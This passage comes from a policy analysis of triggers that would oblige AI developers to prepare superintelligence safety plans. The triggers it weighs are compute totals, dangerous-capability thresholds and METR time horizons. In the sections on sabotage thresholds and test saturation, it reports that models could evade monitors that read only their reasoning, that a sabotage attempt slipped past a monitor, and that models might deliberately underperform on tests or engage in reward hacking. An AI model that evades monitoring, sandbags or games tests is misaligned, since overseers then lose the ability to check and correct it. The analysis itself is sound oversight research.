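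I would not rely heavily on the result for large models, because it is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude from experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at run time

Training compute is also a less reliable guide to what a model can do when the model can think for longer. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this extra training can take very little compute for the improvement it brings. California and New York include it in their totals, but when it takes so little compute, it adds little to the total. Epoch AI found too little public data to establish how fast such training is growing.

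According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The second model uses more compute each time somebody uses it, and no law counts that compute.

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known example of a compute threshold missing a capable model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. Epoch AI believes o1 was above 10^25 FLOP, while R1 was at less than half that, so the EU's presumption covered o1 but not R1. Inflection-2.5 is an older example that doesn't involve long reasoning. Inflection reported using 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2 and 40% of GPT-4's compute to train the stronger Inflection-2.5, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI still listed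 Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP because it assumed a better model could not have used less compute than Inflection-2.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests scoring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and run-time compute. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of another's compute gets the same score if it uses a hundred times as much at run time. Unlike training compute, run-time compute isn't fixed for a given model, because it depends on how long a user lets the model think. The trigger would therefore have to specify a setting, such as the most compute the developer itself ever uses on one task.

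### Ways round a compute line

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, a distilled version of a 10^27 FLOP model would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold in California and New York. New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition in the amended act has no such clause.

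Distillation is less of a problem for a planning trigger if the duty falls on the company, because a developer that distils its own large model already crossed the compute threshold when it trained that model. The trigger would still miss a company that distils another developer's model and never does a large training run itself.

A developer can't avoid California's threshold by splitting a training run into stages, because the total includes any compute the developer later adds to an earlier model. The EU's guidelines are looser about stages carried out by different companies. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that a company modifying someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Four companies that each added 30% of the original compute would together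 more than double the total without any of them meeting that test. A company could also train several specialist models, each just under the threshold, and send every question to the most suitable one.

Moving spending from training to use is harder to prevent, but the company pays again every time the model runs. The European Commission puts the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run in the tens of millions, so few companies would change how they build a model just to avoid writing a plan. Companies might do so if the plan contained binding conditions for stopping.

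### The argument since 2024

In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for using compute thresholds as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cites them on thresholds above which developers must report training or accept monitoring, and above which governments might ban training. Compute thresholds are attractive in practice because compute is quantifiable and large amounts of it are hard to hide, for the reasons Miotti gives.

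Sara Hooker argued the opposite in the same year, calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

Hooker has been largely right about the drift. Within a year, DeepSeek-R1 was released with less training compute than the EU's threshold, which has not changed. But it is too early to say that thresholds fail to reduce risk, since the laws that use them are new and require fairly little. Legislators have mostly sided with Heim and Koessler, while adding a second test so that compute is not the only criterion.

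Both arguments were about models in general, but a planning trigger only needs to cover whichever company is likely to reach superintelligence first. That company will probably have a great deal of compute, even if some of the companies that follow it do not. A compute trigger could fail if automated research produces large efficiency gains without larger training runs, which is also the situation in which a plan matters most.

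### Triggers for a whole company

The alternative is to count everything a company does. New York's original act came close to this by covering companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's, which is annual revenue above $500 million.

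Revenue is a poor substitute trigger. A well-funded laboratory with no product could build superintelligence without ever earning $500 million. The test also uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that passed $500 million early in 2027 would not count as large until 2028.

Research spending is a more relevant measure, and listed companies already publish audited figures for it. But it includes salaries, so a company that replaces researchers with AI could do more research for the same money. A dollar threshold on compute has a similar flaw, because training runs of the same size can fall below it as chips get cheaper. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, had such a threshold. According to the California State Assembly, it covered models above 10^26 FLOP only if the training also cost more than $100 million.

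Total research compute avoids most of these problems. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips running at half speed, as in the Commission's example. They perform about 5 × 10^19 operations a second, or 1.6 × 10^27 a year. The company could complete 15 training runs a year just below 10^26 without crossing California's threshold, but a threshold on its annual total would catch it. The total also includes the experiments behind new algorithms, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* notes depend on compute too, and the compute the company's own models use to do AI research, which a count of training compute leaves out.

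Some of the treaty proposals already limit computing speed as well as total compute. *How to Catch a GPU* gives Miotti's limit as 10^19 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^27 operations would take more than three years.

A usable clause might require a plan from any company that, with its affiliates, performs more than a set number of operations in any 12 months on training, experiments, generating training data, and running AI that does AI research. The total should include work done on chips rented from a cloud provider. It should exclude computation used to serve outside customers, which can be very large and has little to do with how close a company is to superintelligence. That exclusion is the easiest part to abuse, because the same chips can serve customers by day and run experiments at night, and an auditor would need the company's job records to tell the two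 apart. Companies do not publish their totals, so the first step in setting the threshold would be to require them to report those totals.

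## Using dangerous-capability thresholds as the trigger

Companies already publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities, mainly in biology and hacking, so a drafter who cannot wait for them to report their compute can start from those results. The thresholds that developers already use for safeguards could also trigger a duty to plan.

### How a developer tests a threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows most of the procedure for biology. The procedure starts with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and what currently stops them. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns novices who want to create a known severe threat. The company thinks their main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that comes from running experiments and fixing the ones that fail.

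Nobody can safely test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, so the developer picks proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skill. OpenAI used four sets of questions on laboratory troubleshooting and set its threshold at a high level of expert performance on each.

| Test | Questions | Line | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
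| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full ability. Testers try different prompts and tools, and they must decide how to score refusals. That choice decided the result of the third test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, ten short of the line, but counting its 16 refusals as correct brought the total to 54. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves out refused questions, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Developers can avoid the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which isn't trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its harder biology tests, but it still describes all its results as a lower bound on what the model could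 do.

Next, in expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and judge whether its answers would work. In one of SecureBio's tests, a response from Astra received full marks on both criteria, the first SecureBio had seen do so. But expert reviewers doubted that it would be reliable in practice, which an automatic score would have missed.

The most direct evidence comes from human uplift trials. Researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary resources, set both the same safe laboratory task, and compare the results. These trials are slow, and OpenAI rated Astra without waiting for new ones. It had run some on earlier models, and it says further trials might change its conclusion about Astra.

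Astra was above the line on three of the four tests, so OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High. Astra fell short on all four tests for the "Critical" threshold, which covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI set three of the lines partly by surveying 14 outside experts and says that choosing the lines was difficult.

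The scores are fairly reproducible. When SecureBio ran its virology test on a pre-release version of Astra, the model scored 57.8%, close to OpenAI's figures. Two auditors could agree on a score and still disagree about whether it means the model can help someone make a weapon.

### What the thresholds say

The three leading frameworks describe overlapping dangers in different words. The table paraphrases Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's thresholds as it applied them to Astra in September, and Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework.

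| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons; a second threshold covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | High: meaningfully helps novices create known severe threats; Critical: helps experts create new ones, or does all the engineering alone | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
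| Hacking | No threshold of its own | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Sabotage | Has extensive access, and enough autonomy and subterfuge, that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely | Not one of the three categories in which it rated Astra | Two levels, based on whether the company can rule out the model undermining human control |

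Much of this wording needs a baseline to mean anything. Whether a model "significantly" helps depends on what help people already had, including from last year's models. In its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline and describes the kind of team it has in mind, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. But Anthropic says in the same policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI doesn't define how many systems count as "many" in its hacking threshold.

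DeepMind's sabotage levels measure a model's ability to undermine human oversight. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without further safeguards the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second when the company cannot rule this out even with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The company's inability to rule out the risk is part of the definition of these levels, whereas in biology it has become the usual verdict by default.

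### What happened when models reached them

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. ASL-3 is the third of its safety levels and adds filters against misuse and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic activated these protections because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established that the model could.

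OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. In February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High in hacking, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

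Between those dates, OpenAI tightened its security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the public release on 3 September, 28 days after the first finding.

The next table shows how much notice the public had of each crossing, measured from the company's first warning about its upcoming models to the day it treated one as having reached the threshold.

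| Crossing | Warning | Crossing | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology (ASL-3) | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days |
| OpenAI, biology (High) | February 2025 | July 2025 | nearly five months |
| OpenAI, hacking (High) | December 2025 | February 2026 | about two months |
| OpenAI, hacking (Critical) | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days |

The lighter plan in the earlier example takes 2.9 months to write and another 7.5 to carry out. The longest warning here, nearly five months, is enough time to write the plan but less than half the time needed to write it and carry it out. Neither hacking warning is long enough even to write it. A developer that waits for the warning before starting its plan therefore won't have carried it out when the trigger fires. OpenAI gave less than a month's warning even though it had been watching for a Critical model for over two and a half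 years, since publishing the first version of its framework in December 2023.

Forecasts did not help much either. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then outpaced its projections. A threshold four doublings away would have seemed 32 months away under the first estimate and about 19 under the second.

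Warning time starts at the crossing and doesn't include any notice before it. If the danger arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies, Anthropic crossed its threshold 19 to 31 months beforehand, which is enough time for the lighter plan and just about enough for the demanding one. OpenAI crossed its Critical threshold only four to 16 months beforehand, so the lighter plan would be ready in time only if the danger arrives after about mid-July 2027.

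A biology trigger adopted in early 2025 would therefore have fired at about the right time. That counts in its favour, but the timing would probably have been luck, because an AI's ability to help novices in a laboratory is unconnected to the automation of AI research two years later.

### The AI Security Institute's network test

A big advantage of these thresholds is that outsiders already test for them. SecureBio tests for dangerous capabilities in biology, and the security company Irregular tests for them in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute can test models before release and has no product to sell.

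The AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike an earlier network, Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim is to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a route into such a network on its own.

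Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%. The institute said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

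However, the conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do to a well-built but undefended network, but weaker evidence of what they could do to a company whose staff would notice an attack. Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for a planning trigger, because the trigger depends on how capable the model is.

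In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the AI Security Institute's earlier, weakly defended network. The institute reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Seven months later, in November, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder network, which had taken five months to build, on every attempt. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

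Even a capable, independent tester can take months to report. The institute published its results on 1 December, 117 days after OpenAI's first finding and 89 days after the release of GPT-6 Astra. METR took a similar time, 113 days, to review Anthropic's models. Waiting for published outside confirmation would have delayed the trigger by about four months, so a company's own finding should be enough to start the duty.

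### When the tests run out

A test is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer show which model is stronger. This is now common. OpenAI retired two older hacking tests for this reason, and Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the replacements, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of the flaws during training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. OpenAI may also retire two of the three biology tests that supported Astra's High rating.

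Karnofsky predicted in 2024 that easy tests would become less informative as models improved. When models were weak, failing an easy test was good evidence that they were far from dangerous. He expected that for stronger models, easy tests would provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. He added that a model that passed the hardest practical test might still be unable to cause the harm in the real world, but that developers should act as if it probably could.

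Harder tests still exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on tasks using real software and hardware, success rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, so a trigger set at the first Elite success would not yet have been met. OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical anyway, partly because experts saw it break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

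Saturation does less harm to a planning trigger than to a safeguard rule, where a false alarm can delay a product or block legitimate users. But a company with poor tests gets the same "cannot rule out" verdict as a company with a dangerous model. A company that wants to avoid the trigger can also claim to have ruled out a capability by citing a weak test, or one on which the model deliberately did badly.

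One remedy is to make developers name in advance the tests and scores that would rule out the capability. The trigger would fire if a model exceeded those scores, or if the developer retired a test as saturated without having a harder one ready for its next model. This would make the verdict easier to check and give companies a reason to build new tests early. Another option is to track how much time and money models need to complete a task after their success rate has reached its ceiling. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one needed less than half the time and money.

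### Does a crossing say anything about superintelligence?

The most serious objection is that skill in biology or hacking is weak evidence of how close superintelligence is. For example, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in hacking, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, all in the same month. A drafter would have concluded that a plan was overdue, due or not yet necessary, depending on the category used.

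The gap also appears between successive models. Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at hacking but hardly better at the biological prediction tasks that OpenAI uses for its Critical threshold. On one task, the score went from 0.529 to 0.528, with a cutoff of 0.600. On another, it went from 0.43 to 0.45, with a cutoff of 0.75. If that continues, AI could take over AI research before any model reaches Critical in biology. A developer that took the sensible precaution of removing most dangerous biology from its training data could even avoid a biology trigger all the way to superintelligence.

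Hacking ability is a better guide. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the AI Security Institute believes that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as autonomy and programming. AI research depends on the same abilities, so a model that makes a large jump in hacking has probably also become more useful to researchers. However, Astra's rating for self-improvement suggests that the two gains can differ noticeably in size.

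The sabotage thresholds are the most relevant, because they concern whether people can keep control of a model. DeepMind's second level is particularly useful because it marks the point at which monitoring a model's written reasoning is no longer enough, and a superintelligence safety plan has to specify what will replace that monitoring.

Astra may already be close to that point. Before Astra's release, the AI Security Institute found that the model could solve, without writing down any reasoning, mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate at following instructions about what its written reasoning should contain was 93%, up from 48%. OpenAI concluded that models like Astra could evade monitors that read only their reasoning, at least when told to.

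Other evidence is more reassuring. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack, although an act of sabotage got past a similar monitor in another test. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors and drew no conclusion about that. Two auditors with this evidence could easily disagree about whether Astra meets DeepMind's second level. A drafter could prevent this disagreement by specifying a monitor, a set of sabotage tasks and the share of them the monitor must catch.

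### Safeguards that lag behind

A good reply to the objection about superintelligence is that a planning trigger does not have to show how near superintelligence is if it shows that a developer is unprepared. A company whose safeguards are not ready when it reaches a threshold it wrote itself, in a field it has tested for years, will probably also be late in preparing for something harder to foresee. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the threshold concerns viruses or computer networks.

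The Astra case partly supports this. OpenAI had to stop work that did not meet its new security requirements, and it spent several weeks strengthening safeguards that it would ideally have had in place beforehand. But it released the model within a month, saying the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. If that is right, the lag was short and OpenAI dealt with it. However, safeguards against misuse are easier to add late than a method for controlling a system more capable than its developers, so a short lag in safeguards against hacking is weak evidence that the lag in control methods would also be short.

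A drafter who accepts the reply could require a plan from any developer whose model reaches a dangerous-capability threshold before the safeguards for that threshold are in place. It is easier to establish when each of these happens than how far away superintelligence is, and a company could avoid the duty only by preparing in time, which is the purpose of the rule. Astra would have met the condition in August. But the safeguards' readiness date is easy to abuse, because the developer currently decides when they are good enough, and this clause would give it a reason to decide early.

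## Using the length of tasks an AI can do alone as the trigger

A model can be an expert hacker and still be unable to complete a research project. If superintelligence comes from AI that does AI research, a drafter may prefer to measure the length of tasks a model can complete without help. METR's time horizon measures this in the hours a skilled human would need, which indicate how hard a task is, though the AI usually finishes several times faster.

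### How METR measures it

To measure the length of a task, METR times skilled people doing it. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It asks them to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

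METR then sets the model to work on each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens. Staff check for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work. Finally they fit a logistic curve to the results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects the model's ability and β reflects how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left-hand side is log 4 ≈ 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With β = 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours, and about a 35% chance of finishing a 32-hour task.

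The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months per doubling to under four

METR first published the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3's at about 110 minutes. Both versions found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

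| Model | First published | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.3 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
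| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | – |

The Opus 4.5 row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes it from METR's data file. The Opus 4.6 row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The last row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the horizon grew 22-fold between o3's release in April 2025 and Astra's in September 2026, or one doubling every 3.7 months.

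The faster pace has lasted longer than some people expected. After METR revised its tasks in January, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Its best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. Growth shows no sign of slowing yet. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Astra reached about 40 hours in September.

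### The proposal to halt at two months

One proposal would replace OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement with a limit on the time horizon. A developer would have to halt development when its model's 50% time horizon passed two months of human work, and an independent body would decide whether it had.

The two-month threshold comes from an estimate that a good researcher, without AI, needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, will accept. A model with that horizon could produce publishable AI research on its own about half the time. The proposal concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive, but treats having a concrete commitment as more important. It also treats a future threshold as politically easier to agree on than a halt today. It calls for independent judges on the grounds that developers have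 a large commercial interest in continuing, and that OpenAI had outside evaluators for GPT-5.5 in biology and hacking but none for self-improvement.

An outside evaluator isn't independent enough to enforce this trigger if it needs the developer's permission to announce that a model has crossed the threshold. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

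### When AI would reach it

A working month is about 167 hours, so two months is 334. The time needed to get there is

months = doubling time × log₂(334 / current horizon)

METR's estimate for Mythos Preview dates from March 2026. The table applies a doubling time of 3.5 months to the estimate and to both ends of its interval.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
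| 8.5 hours | 5.3 | 18.5 | September 2027 |
| 16 hours | 4.4 | 15.3 | June 2027 |
| 55 hours | 2.6 | 9.1 | December 2026 |

By Astra's release in early September, the same three starting points would have grown to about 26, 48 and 167 hours. Astra's reported 40 hours, a working week, lies between the lower two, so the central forecast has held up reasonably well and the earliest date looks wrong. If task length doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, it will reach 334 hours in about 11 months, around August 2027. If the old seven-month doubling time returned, that would take until mid-2028.

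The proposal's estimate was "roughly, hopefully, two years" of preparation. That estimate may include every hour in two months, even nights and weekends, which gives a threshold of 1,460 hours and almost 23 months of preparation, starting from Mythos Preview. METR counts only the time people spend working on a task, so 334 hours is the better conversion of two months. A drafter should write the threshold in hours, because the two conversions give preparation times that differ by more than seven months.

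Even the later reading is useless for a planning trigger if danger arrives in 2027. Suppose a drafter accepts that development should halt when AI can do 334-hour tasks alone, and wants the plan in effect by then. The lighter plan needs 15.3 months of warning, or 4.25 doublings, so its trigger should be about 18 hours. The demanding plan needs 23.4 months, so its trigger should be under four hours. Models reached 18 hours around the time of Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.5 had already passed the lower trigger in 2025.

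A two-month horizon may also be too long to serve as the danger point. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that companies would need models with six-month horizons, expected in early 2028, to double their research speed. METR estimated that Anthropic had reached about that speed-up in October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of around a week. Anthropic's internal models may have longer horizons, but probably not six months.

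### Running out of long tasks

This trigger is appealing because the horizon is a public number in units anyone can understand, and its growth has been steady enough to forecast a year ahead. However, the measurement is least reliable at the lengths that matter for this trigger. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the proposed threshold is 21 times longer than that.

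METR's January set had too few long tasks. Only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) reported measured human times for just five of them. By March, Cotra considered the set nearly saturated and did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. METR had first estimated 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure within two weeks after correcting a statistical mistake. A trigger set at 13 hours would have fired on the first estimate, even though the corrected one was below the threshold.

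METR's November update added much longer tasks, although their lengths are estimates. Properly measuring thirty tasks of 334 hours, with four attempts at each, would take about 40,000 hours of skilled work, or $4 million at $100 an hour. Each attempt would also take two months, during which the AI's horizon would grow by almost half, so somebody has to commission the tasks well before a model gets close to them.

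Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated horizons more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain timings and failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timings were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. At the current pace, an error that large would move the date when an AI crosses the threshold by more than four months either way. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the resulting bias could change the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it.

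Extrapolation is also risky because longer tasks aren't always much harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nobody knows whether there is another range between a week and two months where difficulty barely rises. If there is, models could cross it in a single release, eliminating most of the expected warning.

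With intervals this wide, a drafter has to specify which end sets off the trigger. If the interval for Astra's successors is proportionally as wide as the one for Mythos Preview, its upper end would pass 334 hours around January 2027, when the central estimate would be only 97 hours. Its lower end would not pass 334 hours until about November 2027. A planning trigger should use the upper end, because a false alarm does much less harm than a miss.

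METR also can't measure every model promptly. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and the group's capacity is limited. It published no new horizon on its public page between 8 May and at least early October, and its figures for Astra appeared on 20 November, 78 days after the model's release. At the current pace, the horizon would more than triple in the six months between May and the November update.

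### Reliability and real work

A trigger that requires 80% success instead of 50% would be reached many months later. In METR's original paper, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which is 2.3 doublings, or more than eight months at today's pace. The gap was larger for Opus 4.6, which METR first estimated at 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over an hour for 80%, a difference of nearly 14 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

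A 50% success rate is the better threshold for requiring a plan, because a company that can run a model many times and keep the successes doesn't need it to work every time, particularly where it can check the results automatically. A halt might reasonably wait for 80%.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear scoring rules, while much real work is harder to check. METR also compares the AI to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project. A professional who knows the code would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do what that person does in a day. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automated tests in one popular benchmark.

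METR tried to cover this kind of work in its November update. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the result suggests that a long time horizon on software tasks overstates how close AI is to replacing researchers.

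In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. Extrapolating the trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. According to Naam, this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The extrapolation probably exaggerates the gap. If Astra's 80% horizon is five to 14 times shorter than its 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is roughly three to eight hours, still 14 to 40 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% on them at any length. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the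 extrapolated horizon did.

If Naam is right, the trigger is likely to fire early. That would waste some work if the trigger only required a plan, but it would be a poor reason to halt a company. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests the trigger could instead fire late, since research there seems to have sped up while models still lacked judgement.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A trigger such as "a two-month horizon" is therefore too vague unless it specifies the tasks. For superintelligence, the most relevant tasks are in AI research.

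### The Epoch Capabilities Index as an alternative

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on one set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using the same results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The score isn't tied to how long tasks take people, which lets the index include almost any benchmark but leaves the score without an obvious meaning.

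In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly matched it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points in about two months is roughly twice that pace. Epoch AI had the Fable score two days after the model's release, compared with METR's detection lag of 78 days for Astra.

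The two-month proposal's threshold of 334 hours corresponds to a score of roughly 182. The horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, while the best score rises 14 points a year, so each doubling corresponds to about 4.2 points. Astra needs about three more doublings, or 13 points, to reach the threshold. The best model scores 174 and, at 14 points a year, would reach 182 in about seven months, around June 2027. This is close to the date calculated from the horizon itself, but both calculations assume that past trends continue, and Naam's criticism applies to this kind of conversion.

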